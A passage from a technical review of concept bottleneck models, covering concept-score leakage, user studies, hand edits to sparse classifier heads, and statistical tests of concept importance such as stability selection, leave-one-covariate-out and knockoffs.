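$$\text{Clarity}=\frac{3}{\frac1S+\frac1P+\frac1A}$$

This is a harmonic mean, so one very low value makes the measure low. The table gives the bird results with the smaller of two CLIP backbones, with each method at the setting that maximises its Clarity. The number of open gates follows from the published sparsity.

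| Source of concept scores | Gate | Accuracy (%) | Open gates per picture | Concepts truly present (%) | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP similarity | L1 | 58.7 | 6 | 18 | 0.36 |
| CLIP similarity | L0 | 76.6 | 51 | 15 | 0.32 |
| CLIP similarity | Bernoulli | 69.7 | 14 | 20 | 0.40 |
| Trained on human labels | L1 | 71.2 | 23 | 44 | 0.63 |
| Trained on human labels | L0 | 73.5 | 56 | 33 | 0.54 |
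| Trained on human labels | Bernoulli | 69.6 | 12 | 53 | 0.69 |

The two Bernoulli rows have nearly the same accuracy and sparsity, but only a fifth of the selected concepts are in the picture with CLIP, compared with about half with human labels. In the two photographs the paper prints, about a tenth of the attributes are present, so picking concepts at random would be right about 10% of the time. A list of six concepts from the first row is easy to read, but on average only one of them is true of the bird.

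The scores themselves are much of the problem. A picture with a given bird attribute has a higher CLIP similarity than a picture without it only 54% of the time, which is close to guessing. With scores trained on human labels, this rises to 88%. On the scenes, the figures are 75% for CLIP and 95% for the trained scores.

The choice of gate matters less than the source of the scores. The L0 models look worse partly because they leave far more gates open, and Panousis and Marcos found that the three methods have similar accuracy at similar sparsity. Bernoulli gates selected slightly more correct concepts, but L1 had the highest Clarity on the scenes with CLIP scores. Within each method, closing more gates generally raised the share of correct concepts, so sparsity helps somewhat. Clarity counts using the absence of a concept as a mistake, even though a model can have good reason to do so.

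### The defence of leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga's argument that incomplete concept lists make some leakage necessary rests on a formal condition for completeness:

$$I(Y;X\mid C)\approx 0$$

Once the true concepts C are known, the image X adds almost no information about the class Y. In an experiment on the bird data, shortening the concept list hurt models that limit leakage more than it hurt the others.

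Parisini and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from the same fact. They advise first training several classifiers on the true concept labels. If even a complex classifier does badly and nobody can supply more concepts, they consider the task unsuitable for a concept-based model. On the bird data, a classifier trained on the true attributes reached 100% accuracy with the full list and 84% after they removed a large share of it. Leakage is therefore unnecessary with the full list, at least in principle, but valuable with the shortened one.

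In defending leaky models, Espinosa Zarlenga grants that their concept scores don't let someone fully reconstruct their reasoning, that corrections may work badly when the images change, and that worries about models exploiting accidental patterns are legitimate. Espinosa Zarlenga replies to the first point that a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions either if its list of concepts is incomplete. This seems to confuse predicting the right class with explaining the prediction. A model that uses only the named concepts may predict the wrong class, but those concepts still account for the prediction it made. The named concepts don't fully account for a leaky model's prediction, so its weights describe only part of what those concepts were supposed to explain.

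One test on the robots gives a rough idea of how much leakage can improve accuracy. The concept list lacked four of the ten foot types, which appeared on 40% of the test robots. A plain CBM classified 77.6% of robots correctly. A concept embedding model, which represents each concept by a vector and so has room for unlisted information, classified 85.8% correctly, a gain of about eight points. After the experimenters corrected all the concepts, the gain shrank to about two points (85.7% against 87.6%), and neither model beat the 88% of an ordinary network. The embedding model is also harder to interpret, because a linear layer over vectors gives each concept many weights for every class, and a person can't read any of them as the weight of the concept.

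## User studies and edits to the weights

Sparse heads are meant to be read by people, so several research groups have tested their models in user studies. The studies measure three outcomes: whether people can predict what the model will do, whether they find its explanations plausible, and whether they make better decisions with its help. A model can do well on one and badly on another.

### Predicting the model

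Wong and colleagues tested whether workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, could predict a model's output. Each task concerned one ImageNet class, but the workers weren't told which. They saw five unnamed features that the head used to recognise the class, each shown as a synthetic picture that strongly activates it, with its weight on a scale from 0 to 100. They then picked the one of three photographs that best matched the features. An answer was correct if the model gave that photograph the highest probability of belonging to the class.

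The study covered 100 classes, with ten tasks per class for each head and five workers per task. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Guessing would give 33.3%.

| Tasks | Dense head | Sparse head |
|---|---|---|
| All | 35.6 | 63.0 |
| Correct photograph shows the class | 44.0 | 72.2 |
| Correct photograph shows something else | 30.6 | 57.3 |

The last row is the most informative because it covers only the tasks, about six in ten, where the photograph the model ranked highest did not show the object in the synthetic pictures. On the other tasks, workers could have answered correctly by recognising the object and choosing a photograph of it, which would tell us little about whether they understood the model. Workers who saw the sparse head's features did much better than chance on the tasks in the last row.

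The comparison put the dense head at a disadvantage, though. The workers saw five features, chosen at random from those with more than 5% of the largest weight. The sparse head used about 39 features per class, so five were a reasonable sample. The dense head used 2,048, and hundreds may have passed the 5% threshold. Some of the 27-point gap therefore probably reflects how much of each head the workers saw, not how easy the features were to understand. This is still a practical advantage of sparse heads, since nobody can look through hundreds of features.

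In another of their studies, workers saw six photographs that strongly activated a single feature, three from each of two classes, and said whether the photographs had a pattern in common. They found a pattern in 20% more cases for features from the sparse head, so the features it selects seem somewhat easier to recognise.

Neither study used named concepts. Names are quicker to read than synthetic pictures, but they would help people predict a model's output only if the concept scores measured what the names describe.

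### Finding an explanation plausible

Oikarinen and colleagues first tested whether their model's concept scores matched the concepts' names. For each of the 4,505 concepts in their ImageNet model, three Mechanical Turk workers looked at the ten highest-scoring photographs and rated from 1 to 5 how well the name described them. The average was 3.91, compared with 3.65 for the backbone's own features, which an automatic method had named. Four of the researchers also rated a sample without knowing which model each item came from. They gave both lower ratings, averaging 3.66 and 3.30 respectively.

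These ratings are decent evidence that most scores are highest on photographs that fit the concept. But ten photographs out of 50,000 cover only the very top of a score's range. The head also uses differences between ordinary photographs, and it treats low scores as evidence that the concept is absent. A score could leak a lot of information about the class in the rest of its range and still get a 5.

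In a second task, workers saw a photograph with two explanations of the same correct prediction and said which was more reasonable. Each explanation listed the five concepts that contributed most, without any numbers. The study used 350 photographs, with three workers for each comparison.

Workers found Label-free CBM's explanation more reasonable than an ordinary network's in 64.2% of ratings when the ordinary network had a dense head, and in 65.2% when it had a sparse head. After the researchers dropped workers who had contradicted themselves, the figures rose to 74.4% and 78.8%. Workers clearly preferred the concept model, and it made little difference whether the ordinary network's head was sparse or dense.

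Oikarinen and colleagues had not expected this. They suggest it happened because the two heads often have similar top concepts, even though the top five explain only a few percent of a dense head's decision and often 60% to 70% of a sparse head's. The workers couldn't see those percentages, so their task left out the main benefit of sparsity, which is that a short list of concepts accounts for most of the decision.

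The lists also left out every concept with a below-average score, to avoid confusing people. Such concepts can be a substantial part of a real explanation. Srivastava and colleagues found that they made up 23.1% of the top five contributions for bird photographs in Label-free CBM and 0.56% in VLG-CBM.

Srivastava and colleagues ran a similar study of VLG-CBM, with three workers rating each of 200 images. A rating of 3 meant that both explanations were equally reasonable, and 5 meant that VLG-CBM's was much more reasonable. The average was 3.33 against Label-free CBM and 3.38 against LM4CV. The paper's scores for the other two models, 2.67 and 2.62, are 6 minus VLG-CBM's scores, so they add no information. The preference is small, but with 600 ratings per comparison and a standard deviation of 1.54, it is unlikely to be due to chance.

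Label-free CBM and LM4CV did almost equally well against VLG-CBM in the workers' ratings. Yet cutting each bird class to five weights, as described earlier, changed about half of Label-free CBM's decisions and nearly all of LM4CV's. The ratings hardly reflect this big difference in how much a reader can learn from a list of five concepts. Srivastava and colleagues left LaBo out of the study because its top five concepts account for a negligible share of each prediction. This was sensible, since workers could still have rated such a list highly.

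### Deciding better

*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) lists several studies, including one by Schrodi and colleagues, in which people found concept-based explanations easy to interpret. Most of this research didn't measure whether people made better decisions. The two exceptions it cites, by Das and colleagues (2023) and Furby and colleagues (2025), relied mostly on games and had only 13 to 15 people per group.

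Their own experiments were much larger, with 705 participants from the UK after exclusions. In one, 363 people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent. In the other, 342 people decided which of two sparrow species a photograph showed. Each person classified ten items, eight of which the model got right. The researchers divided participants into four groups. The first received no help, the second saw the model's prediction, and the third saw the prediction with six concepts marked as detected or not detected. The fourth saw the same display as the third but could switch concepts on and off, which updated the prediction.

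The table gives the percentage of items that each group classified correctly. The model alone would have scored 80%.

| Help | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76 | 73 |
| Prediction | 81 | 79 |
| Prediction and concepts | 83 | 82 |
| Prediction and switchable concepts | 83 | 83 |

On the emails, all three kinds of help were significantly better than none, and they did not differ significantly from one another. On the sparrows, only the two groups with concepts did significantly better than the unaided group, but neither was significantly better than the group that saw just the prediction. The experiments therefore show that help from a concept model improves decisions, but they don't clearly show that the concepts cause the improvement.

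Concepts might be most useful when the model is wrong, because a person could notice a mistake in them and reject the prediction. The email results gave some sign of this. On emails the model got wrong, people who saw fixed concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the prediction (p = 0.047).

The results for sparrows don't support this finding. The published averages imply that unaided people were right on about 69% of the photographs that the model got wrong, while those who saw fixed concepts were right on only about 50%. Rounding makes both figures approximate, and the difference was not statistically significant. Still, the difference suggests that showing people concepts can make them more willing to accept a wrong answer.

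People were more likely to change a concept that the model had wrong than one it had right. On the sparrows, they changed 33% of the wrong concepts and 5% of the right ones. On the emails, where it is harder to say whether a concept is present, they changed 22% and 9%. But about a third of the people who had switches never used them. Without those people, the accuracy of the sparrow group with switches rises to 86%, significantly better than the 79% for the prediction alone (p = 0.049).

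Bogani and colleagues conclude that concept models can outperform help without explanations if the task is hard, the concepts are easy to identify and people interact with them. The comparison behind this conclusion is weak, because people who chose to use the switches may also have been more careful. They reply that self-selection is unlikely to explain everything, since excluding people who didn't use the switches made no difference on the emails. That is a fair point, but care may matter more when the task is unfamiliar.

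The experiments provide even less evidence about sparse weights. The display didn't show any weights, although the email instructions indicated which class each concept favoured. The head had only six weights, and no group saw a dense head for comparison. These studies therefore didn't test whether sparse weights help people make better decisions than dense ones do.

### Checking a reading by changing the input

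A reader of a head can also test a specific conclusion by acting on it. Wong and colleagues did this with two classifiers of toxic comments. Other researchers had found that the first, Toxic-BERT, treated words for religions, nationalities and other identities as signs of toxicity, but they had needed extra labels for the groups that comments mentioned to measure this. In a sparse head on the same network, such words made up 27% of the word clouds for features that counted towards "toxic". In the dense head, they made up only 7.5%, even across the ten features with the largest weights, so a reader could easily have missed the problem.

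In the second classifier, Debiased-BERT, identity words appeared to count against toxicity. The three printed comments described earlier are examples of this effect. In the full experiment, adding "christianity" to the end of comments that the sparse version had correctly rated as toxic changed 74.4% of them to "not toxic".

A sparse head is a new model, so a finding about it may not apply to the original. Wong and colleagues ran the same altered comments through Debiased-BERT with its dense head, which rated 62.2% of them as not toxic. The share of changed decisions could be lower, because the dense version may have rated some of the comments as not toxic before they were altered. Still, the original model very probably has the same problem.

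A comparison with a neutral word, such as "furniture", would have made the case stronger, because any odd word at the end of a comment might lower its score a little. Even so, this is about the best example of a useful reading of sparse weights. It suggested that the model still had a problem its developers had tried to remove, and a test on real inputs then supported this.

Wong and colleagues tried something similar with the sentiment classifier. They picked a feature that counted a word in the sentence as positive, then replaced the word with one that pushes the same feature the other way. Changing "something likable about the marquis" to "something irritating about the marquis" lowered the score from 0.73 to 0.34. These swaps changed the decision 73.1% of the time with the sparse head and 52.2% with the dense one. This is weaker evidence, because almost any sentiment classifier should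 react to "irritating". The difference may mostly mean that the sparse head's features separate positive from negative words more cleanly.

They also used the weights to investigate mistakes. For 26% of the errors made by an ImageNet model with a sparse head, setting a single feature to zero would have corrected the prediction. Workers then looked at some of these photographs without knowing the correct or predicted class. In 70.7% of cases, they agreed that the feature behind the error matched the photograph, compared with 16.6% for a randomly chosen feature. So the model had often detected something that was in the photograph, such as the red tips on an object it mistook for maracas, and the mistake came from how the head used that feature.

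### Editing the head

Oikarinen and colleagues went further and changed the weights of their ImageNet model by hand. They looked for misclassified photographs whose label and concept scores both seemed right, so that the fault probably lay in the head. For each photograph they chose a concept that scored high and mattered more for the true class than for the predicted one. They then raised its weight for the true class and lowered it for the predicted class by the same amount:

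$$\Delta w=\frac{\Delta s+m}{2z}$$

Here Δs is the wrong class's lead, m is the margin by which the right class should win, and z is the concept's score for the photograph.

In one case the model mistook a hamper for a shopping basket. Two of the five highest-scoring concepts were "a fishing net" and "made of rope or string". The researchers chose "made of rope or string" because hampers are more often woven. As an invented example, suppose the basket led by 0.8, the desired margin was 0.4 and the concept scored 3.0. Each class's weight on the concept would change by (0.8 + 0.4) / (2 × 3.0) = 0.2. This would add 0.6 to the hamper's class score and subtract 0.6 from the basket's, so the hamper would lead by 0.4.

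Five such edits changed ten of the model's 4.5 million weights. On the validation photographs, they corrected 38 predictions and made 17 correct ones wrong, which raised accuracy from 71.98% to 72.02%. But these five were the edits that turned out to help, so a typical edit would probably do less well. Some of the 38 corrected predictions may also be for the photographs that prompted the edits, which the formula was bound to correct.

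Schrodi and colleagues use large vision-language models to guide edits of this kind. This could make editing practical for many more errors, but someone would still have to check each edit on other images.

### What a successful edit shows

A successful edit confirms the answer to the model question, because the output changes by exactly the amount the arithmetic predicts. For the photograph that prompted the edit, success is guaranteed, so it is not evidence about the concept. If "a fishing net" had also scored 3.0, the same change to its weights would have corrected the classification of the hamper too.

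The effect on other photographs is evidence because nothing guarantees it. If an edit corrects more predictions than it breaks, the score helps distinguish the two classes in a way that the fitted weights had not fully used. The concept's name plays no part in this. If the researchers had renamed "made of rope or string" to "bird pizza", the same edit would have changed the same predictions.

Changing a weight can improve a model even when the score doesn't measure the named concept at all, as happened with the weight on "knees" in Skirzyński and colleagues' robot experiment.

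Names affected one step of the hamper edit, the choice of concept. Their effect could be tested by having one group of people choose concepts by name and a computer choose at random among concepts with equally high scores for the same photographs. If edits to the concepts chosen by name corrected more classifications of the other photographs and introduced fewer errors, the names would have to carry some information about the scores.

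Correcting a score has the same limit as editing a weight. Oikarinen and colleagues fixed one error by changing the score for "a hat" from 2.70 to 0, the average on the standardised scale. The model's prediction then changed from poke bonnet to strainer, which was correct. This shows that the score caused the error, but not what in the photograph had raised the score.

Finding that out requires changing the photograph. When Schrodi and colleagues removed a saw blade from one, the score for the pattern they associate with saw blades fell from about 0.5 to about 0.25, so the score did respond to the blade. The remaining 0.25 could be an ordinary background level or a response to other parts of the scene. Comparing it with scores for similar scenes that never contained a blade would help tell which.

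## Resampling and statistical tests of a concept's importance

The concepts in a sparse head were selected by one fit to one set of photographs. Another sample might have led to a different selection, and a concept that appears in every selection might still add very little information beyond the other concepts. Statisticians have procedures for both problems, and none requires a person to judge the explanations.

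### How often sampling changes the selection

In the example of "wings" and "feathers", the L1 path starts with the concept that has the higher absolute correlation with the label "bird". The true correlations are 0.60 and 0.55, but both vary from sample to sample, so "feathers" will sometimes come first. With ρ = 0.95 for the correlation between the two scores, the usual large-sample formula for n photographs is

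$$n\,\mathrm{Var}(\hat r_1-\hat r_2)\approx(1-r_1^2)^2+(1-r_2^2)^2-2c$$

$$c=\rho\,(1-r_1^2-r_2^2)-\tfrac12\,r_1r_2\,(1-r_1^2-r_2^2-\rho^2)$$

For samples of 50, the calculation has four steps.

1. The first two terms are (1 − 0.36)² = 0.4096 and (1 − 0.3025)² = 0.4865.
2. The shared part is c = 0.95 × 0.3375 − ½ × 0.33 × (−0.565) = 0.4139.
3. The standard deviation of the difference is √((0.4096 + 0.4865 − 0.8277) / 50) = √(0.0684 / 50) ≈ 0.037.
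4. The true difference of 0.05 is 1.35 standard deviations above zero, and a normal variable falls further below its mean than that about 9% of the time.

"Feathers" enters first in about 9% of samples. The two sample correlations come from the same photographs and nearly the same scores, so they tend to be too high or too low together. Leaving out c, which accounts for this, would raise the figure to 35%. With 100 photographs, "feathers" enters first about 3% of the time, and with 500 almost never. The formula assumes normally distributed scores and labels, so these figures are approximate for a yes-or-no label.

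### Stability selection

*Stability Selection* (Meinshausen and Bühlmann, 2008) uses repeated fitting to select concepts. The procedure draws a random half of the training examples, fits the L1 path, and repeats this about 100 times. For each concept and each λ, it records the share of half-samples in which the concept got a nonzero weight. It then keeps the concepts whose highest share across all λ reaches a threshold, usually between 0.6 and 0.9.

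They tried stability selection on 115 samples of a bacterium, predicting vitamin production from the activity of 4,088 genes. They shuffled the values of all but six genes across the samples, so that any link between a shuffled gene and the vitamin was accidental. An ordinary L1 fit, with λ chosen by cross-validation, included 14 shuffled genes. With stability selection, the first four genes selected were all unshuffled.

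The procedure also comes with a bound on mistakes. Let V be the number of irrelevant concepts it keeps, p the number of concepts on the list, q the average number selected in a half-sample (counting every λ under consideration), and π the threshold. Then

$$E(V)\le\frac{q^2}{(2\pi-1)\,p}$$

With 210 concepts (about the length of Label-free CBM's bird list) and a threshold of 0.9, selecting 35 concepts per half-sample gives a bound of 7.3 false selections, and selecting five gives a bound of 0.15.

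The bound makes the mild assumption that the selection is no worse than random guessing. In practical terms, according to *Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations* (2014), it also assumes that every irrelevant variable is equally likely to be selected. Concept lists probably break this assumption, because an umbrella concept like "looks like a wading bird" is much more likely to be selected than an irrelevant concept that is correlated with nothing.

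*Variable selection with error control* (2011) changes the procedure to use both halves of every split, and *Loss-guided Stability Selection* (2022) notes that the newer bounds need neither assumption. But under these bounds, a selected concept counts as a mistake only if the fitting method rarely selects it, so an umbrella concept that L1 selects every time would not count as one.

Meinshausen and Bühlmann have a better remedy for umbrella concepts, which is to vary the penalty at random as well as the data. Suppose each fit multiplies each concept's L1 penalty by either 1 or 5, with equal probability. In Zhao and Yu's three-variable example, the umbrella concept then stays out if

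$$\tfrac23 m_1+\tfrac23 m_2<m_3$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the multipliers of the two relevant concepts and $m_3$ is that of the umbrella. Three of the eight combinations satisfy this, namely those where $m_3$ is 5 and at least one of the others is 1. With unlimited data, the umbrella concept is therefore selected in 62.5% of fits instead of all of them, while the two relevant concepts are always selected once λ is small enough. A threshold of 0.9 removes the umbrella, but a threshold of 0.6 does not.

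Near-duplicates cause the opposite error. If "wings" and "feathers" were equally correlated with the label and the head had room for only one, each would be selected in half the samples. Both would miss a threshold of 0.6, although every fit had selected one of them. Faletto and Bien (2022), in *Cluster Stability Selection*, proved that this vote splitting happens with two equally good, slightly noisy copies of an important variable. One of their simulations had ten such copies, ten weaker independent variables and 80 irrelevant ones. Each copy was a better predictor than any of the other 90 variables, yet many of the weaker variables were selected more often.

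Their solution is to count how often a fit selects at least one member of a group. The group "wings or feathers" would then score 100%. The groups have to be defined first, and *Quantifying uncertainty and stability among highly correlated predictors* (2025) warns that the results depend heavily on this choice. For a concept head, it makes sense to group concepts by the correlation between their scores, not by their wording.

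Stability selection shows whether the same method would select a concept again from similar data, but not how much the concept adds. Leakage tends to make a concept look more stable, because every half-sample contains the leaked information. For example, the method would probably select the "bird pizza" score described earlier for the cardinal class nearly every time, because that score in effect recognises cardinals.

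### Removing a concept, with and without refitting

A more direct way to measure what a concept adds is to remove it and see how much the error grows. One method sets the concept's standardised score to zero, its average, and keeps the other weights. The other deletes the concept and fits a new head, a method that *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression* (2016) introduced as leave-one-covariate-out, or LOCO. The two methods can give very different answers.

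The table gives the increase in average squared error for two of the heads fitted earlier to "wings" and "feathers".

| Removed | No penalty, same weights | No penalty, refitted | L1, same weights | L1, refitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "feathers" | 0.042 | 0.004 | 0 | 0 |
| "wings" | 0.632 | 0.062 | 0.358 | 0.058 |
| both | 0.364 | 0.364 | 0.358 | 0.358 |

Removing "wings" from the unpenalised head without refitting raises the error from 0.64 to 1.27, which is worse than the error of 1 for a head that ignores both concepts. This happens because the remaining weight of −0.21 on "feathers" was useful only in combination with the weight on "wings". After refitting, "feathers" gets a positive weight and makes up for most of the loss of "wings".

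For an unpenalised least-squares head, the relation between the two answers is exact. Keeping the weights costs $w_j^2$, and refitting costs

$$w_j^2\,(1-R_j^2)$$

where $R_j^2$ is the share of the concept's variance that the other concepts can predict. Here $1-R_j^2$ is 1 − 0.95² = 0.0975, so refitting reduces the cost of removal by about 90%.

Removing the two concepts one at a time, with refitting, raises the unpenalised head's error by 0.066 in total, while removing them together raises it by 0.364. *Shapley Marginal Surplus for Strong Models* (2024) likewise criticises LOCO in general for missing the value of a correlated group. The remedy is to remove the whole group at once, which *xplainfi* (2026) calls leave-one-group-out. The same paper describes the reverse test, fitting a head with only one concept. By that test "feathers" looks valuable, because it explains 30% of the variance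 in the label on its own.

Removing a concept while keeping the same weights addresses the model question, but often with unrealistic inputs, such as high "wings" scores with average "feathers" scores. *Semi-knockoffs* (2026) describes a compromise that keeps the model and replaces the concept's score with a random value that is plausible given the other scores. For "feathers" in the unpenalised head, this would raise the error by 0.008, twice the increase from removing the concept and refitting.

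Removing a concept and refitting the classifier tests whether the concept is related to the label in the data. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (2024) proves that if the fits with and without a feature are both the best possible predictors, a nonzero leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO) value means that the feature is related to the label given the other features. A value near zero can mean either that the concept is irrelevant or that another concept can replace it.

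Leakage can make a redundant concept look valuable under either method. In the earlier example of 80 photographs, a leaky "red head" score and a clean "red crown" score together classified every woodpecker correctly. A classifier refitted without "red head" gets 75% right, so "red head" appears to add 25 percentage points. All of that gain comes from leakage, because the two concepts have identical true labels in that example, and "red head" would add nothing if the classifier used those labels instead of scores.

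Researchers sometimes conclude too much from removal experiments on real models. *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (2026) removed the ten most influential concepts for each of 5,000 pictures, which changed 16.9% of CLIP's predictions. Removing ten random concepts changed 1.4%. The paper takes the gap as evidence that CLIP uses these concepts and that they don't merely reflect spurious correlations. The gap is good evidence that the ranking matches what the model computes, but it can't rule out spurious correlations, because a score that mostly measured the background would also change many predictions when removed.

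### Knockoffs

Removing a concept measures how much it adds in one dataset, but the result could be due to chance in sampling. A conditional-independence test controls the risk of mistaking such a chance result for a real one. Its null hypothesis is that a concept's score is independent of the label once the other scores are known.

Xu, Fukuchi and colleagues (2023), in *Statistically Significant Concept-based Explanation of Image Classifiers via Model Knockoffs*, tested concept scores with knockoffs. A knockoff is an artificial copy of a score, generated without using the class labels. It has the same correlations with the other scores as the original has, so swapping the two leaves the joint distribution of all the scores unchanged. An L1 fit then receives the originals and the copies together, and each concept gets the value

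$$W_j=|\hat b_j|-|\hat b_{j+p}|$$

where $\hat b_j$ is the weight of the original and $\hat b_{j+p}$ that of its copy. An irrelevant concept is as likely to lose to its copy as to beat it. The number of large negative values therefore gives an estimate of how many large positive ones are accidents. The method sets the cutoff t as low as it can while keeping

$$\frac{1+\#\{W_j\le -t\}}{\#\{W_j\ge t\}}\le q$$

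and selects every concept with $W_j\ge t$. This keeps the false discovery rate, the expected share of irrelevant concepts among those selected, at or below q.

Because the numerator is at least 1, a limit of 10% means that the method selects at least ten concepts or none. If a class depends on only five, the method will usually select none. Near-duplicates such as "wings" and "feathers" also weaken the test. If both copies differ from their originals by the same amount, each copy must have a correlation of at least 0.90 with its original, which makes it hard to show that either original is more important than its copy.

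Xu and colleagues first tested the method on 202,599 photographs of celebrities, with artificial class labels that depended on a few randomly chosen concept scores. Knockoffs kept the false discovery rate below the 10% limit, while ordinary L1 selection exceeded it in most settings. When they then used the real labels for the celebrities' gender, knockoffs selected more than 80% of the concepts with a standard CBM.

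They blame the scoring step, since all scores learned from data depend somewhat on the class. Some of the concepts may also be truly related to gender. The knockoff guarantee covers whether a score adds information about the class. A leaky score does, so selecting it is correct by the test's standard even if the named concept is irrelevant. Knockoffs test the scores, and conclusions about the concepts need other evidence.

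As a remedy, Xu and colleagues trained the scoring step and the head together, with an L1 penalty on the head. The method then selected fewer concepts. On coloured pictures of digits, where the class was the digit, it stopped selecting the scores for colour and brightness. But this training could also increase leakage, because it rewards packing information about the class into a few scores. Accuracy rose with the penalty, which is consistent with increased leakage, but they also increased the reward for accuracy at the same time.

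All conditional tests fail when the list has more concepts than the backbone has features, as in Label-free CBM's ImageNet model. Apart from special cases, the other scores then determine each concept's score exactly, so no concept adds anything to the rest and a correct test would find every concept unimportant. The tests need a short list of concepts, or concepts combined into groups.

### Testing by betting

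Teneggi and Sulam (2024), in *I Bet You Did Not Mean That*, tested concepts against a classifier's output instead of the true label. They did not fit a linear head. Their classifiers compare a picture's features with the text "A photo of a …" for each class, and they computed concept scores from the same features. They test three hypotheses, which say that

- the output is independent of the concept score across pictures
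- the output is independent of the concept score once the other scores are known
- for one particular picture, fixing the concept at its observed value doesn't change the distribution of the output, given a few other concepts.

Tests of these hypotheses can give different results for the same concept. The output for "dog" may be related to "stick" across pictures but independent of it once "tail" and "paws" are known. "Fishing" may not matter for English springers in general but may matter for a photograph of one in water.

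Each test is a betting game that starts with a wealth of 1. In the test of the first hypothesis, every round takes two pictures and swaps their concept scores. If the output is independent of the concept, the swapped pairs look like the real ones. A rule learned from earlier rounds compares them and produces a payoff $\kappa_t$ between −1 and 1. With $v_t$ for the share of wealth staked, the wealth becomes

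$$K_t=K_{t-1}(1+v_t\kappa_t)$$

Instead of a swap, the second test uses a random score that is plausible given the other concepts. The third compares outputs for feature vectors that match the picture's other chosen concepts, with and without also matching the concept under test.

If the hypothesis is true, the expected payoff is zero and the chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, so the test rejects the hypothesis when the wealth reaches 20. With a constant stake of 0.4, a steady payoff of 0.5 multiplies the wealth by 1.2 each round and reaches 20 in 17 rounds, while a payoff of 0.25 takes 32. Teneggi and Sulam rank concepts as more important the sooner the test rejects. With 20 concepts, they control false discoveries by requiring a wealth of 400 for the first rejection, 200 for the second, and so on.

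They compared the rankings with those from the weights of Post-hoc CBMs, using eight vision-language models. Rank agreement measures how similarly two models rank the concepts, from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. For ten animal species, they also used an F1 score to measure how well each method's top ten of 20 concepts matched the ten that people had recorded as present.

| Method | Rank agreement, animals | Rank agreement, ten ImageNet classes | F1, animals |
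|---|---|---|---|
| Test ignoring other concepts | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.65 |
| Test given other concepts | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Post-hoc CBM weights | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.53 |

The tests agree across models somewhat better than the weights do, but the standard deviations of the agreement figures are around 0.2. The F1 scores are less impressive than they look, because picking ten of the 20 concepts at random would give about 0.5. The sparse weights score only slightly higher than that, though F1, like Clarity, counts it as a mistake when a classifier uses a concept's absence.

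The third test did much better on individual bird photographs, with an F1 of up to 0.93 and a rank agreement above 0.8. For these photographs, Teneggi and Sulam used human concept labels instead of computed scores. Agreement was lower on the ImageNet classes, between 0.53 and 0.59, where they used computed scores. They attribute the difference partly to the scores and partly to the difficulty of generating plausible features.

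The second test addresses the model question for a classifier without a concept head. For a concept bottleneck model it is nearly redundant because, as Teneggi and Sulam point out, the output of a linear head is independent of a concept, given the others, exactly when that concept's weight is zero. With enough data, the test would just return the list of nonzero weights. Using the true label instead of the output would make the second test address the data question. The first test also counts associations that come through other concepts, so its result is closer to an activation pattern than to a weight.

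A low false-positive rate doesn't protect any of these tests from leakage. *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) compared CLIP scores for pictures of the same class with and without a concept. The average scores were almost identical on the bird photographs. Across the paper's three datasets, CLIP often gave higher scores to pictures without the concept, with failure rates of 40% to 50%. A test on such a score for a beak concept could correctly reject independence because the score tracks the species, and a reader would wrongly conclude that the classifier had seen the beak.

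### Whether a rerun gives the same weights

Stability selection varies the photographs but keeps the scoring step, the concept list and the backbone fixed, although changing any of these can also change the weights. Refitting only the head with another random seed is a poor test, because an elastic net with any L2 penalty has a single best set of weights. If two runs on the same scores give different weights, the solver probably stopped too early.

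Retraining the scoring step is more informative. Two runs of Espinosa Zarlenga's label-trained CBM, described earlier, gave mostly the same top five concepts for each species. Scores obtained in other ways may be less stable: *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) reports that importance values can shift between runs when the concept directions depend on a random choice of comparison images.

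Concepts learned from the features rather than taken from a list can change even more. *Interpreting the linear structure of vision-language model embedding spaces* (2025) trained five sparse autoencoders on the same features, each with 4,096 concepts, and found an average similarity of only 0.16 between their sets of concepts, though the concepts that contributed most to the features were nearly the same in every run.

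Language models also write different lists each time. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) generated five lists for CIFAR-100 with the same prompts and filters. Counting concepts with similar meanings as shared, the average Jaccard overlap between two lists was 0.48. This is the number of shared concepts divided by the number of distinct concepts across both lists. Two lists of 100 concepts with that overlap would share about 65, and even the shared concepts could get different weights.

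Small changes to a picture can alter its explanation too. *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) degraded CIFAR-100 pictures with 15 kinds of corruption and measured the overlap between the concepts before and after. For Label-free CBM, the overlap fell quickly as the corruption got worse, and stayed about 0.35 below the overlap for the paper's own model.

Few recent studies seem to measure directly how a sparse head's weights change across concept lists or backbones. In *Concepts in Motion* (2025), which classifies videos, accuracy had standard deviations of at most 1.1 points when the random choice of representative images changed, but this doesn't show that the weights were stable. Varying the head alone is also not enough, because *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) argues that it explores only a small part of the range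 of almost equally good models. The best direct evidence is still from Teneggi and Sulam, who found rank agreement of 0.36 and 0.45 between Post-hoc CBM weights on different backbones. This suggests that a ranking from one backbone is only a rough guide to the ranking from another.

Repeated runs can expose some concept names that are unrelated to their scores. If the scores are random projections and each run draws new ones, the weight attached to "red head" will change from run to run, because the name has no influence on the score. But repeated runs don't expose the problem when the leakage comes from the labels. VLG-CBM's labelling rule would tie "bird pizza" to the cardinal in every run, so its weight could be reproducible even though it has nothing to do with pizza.
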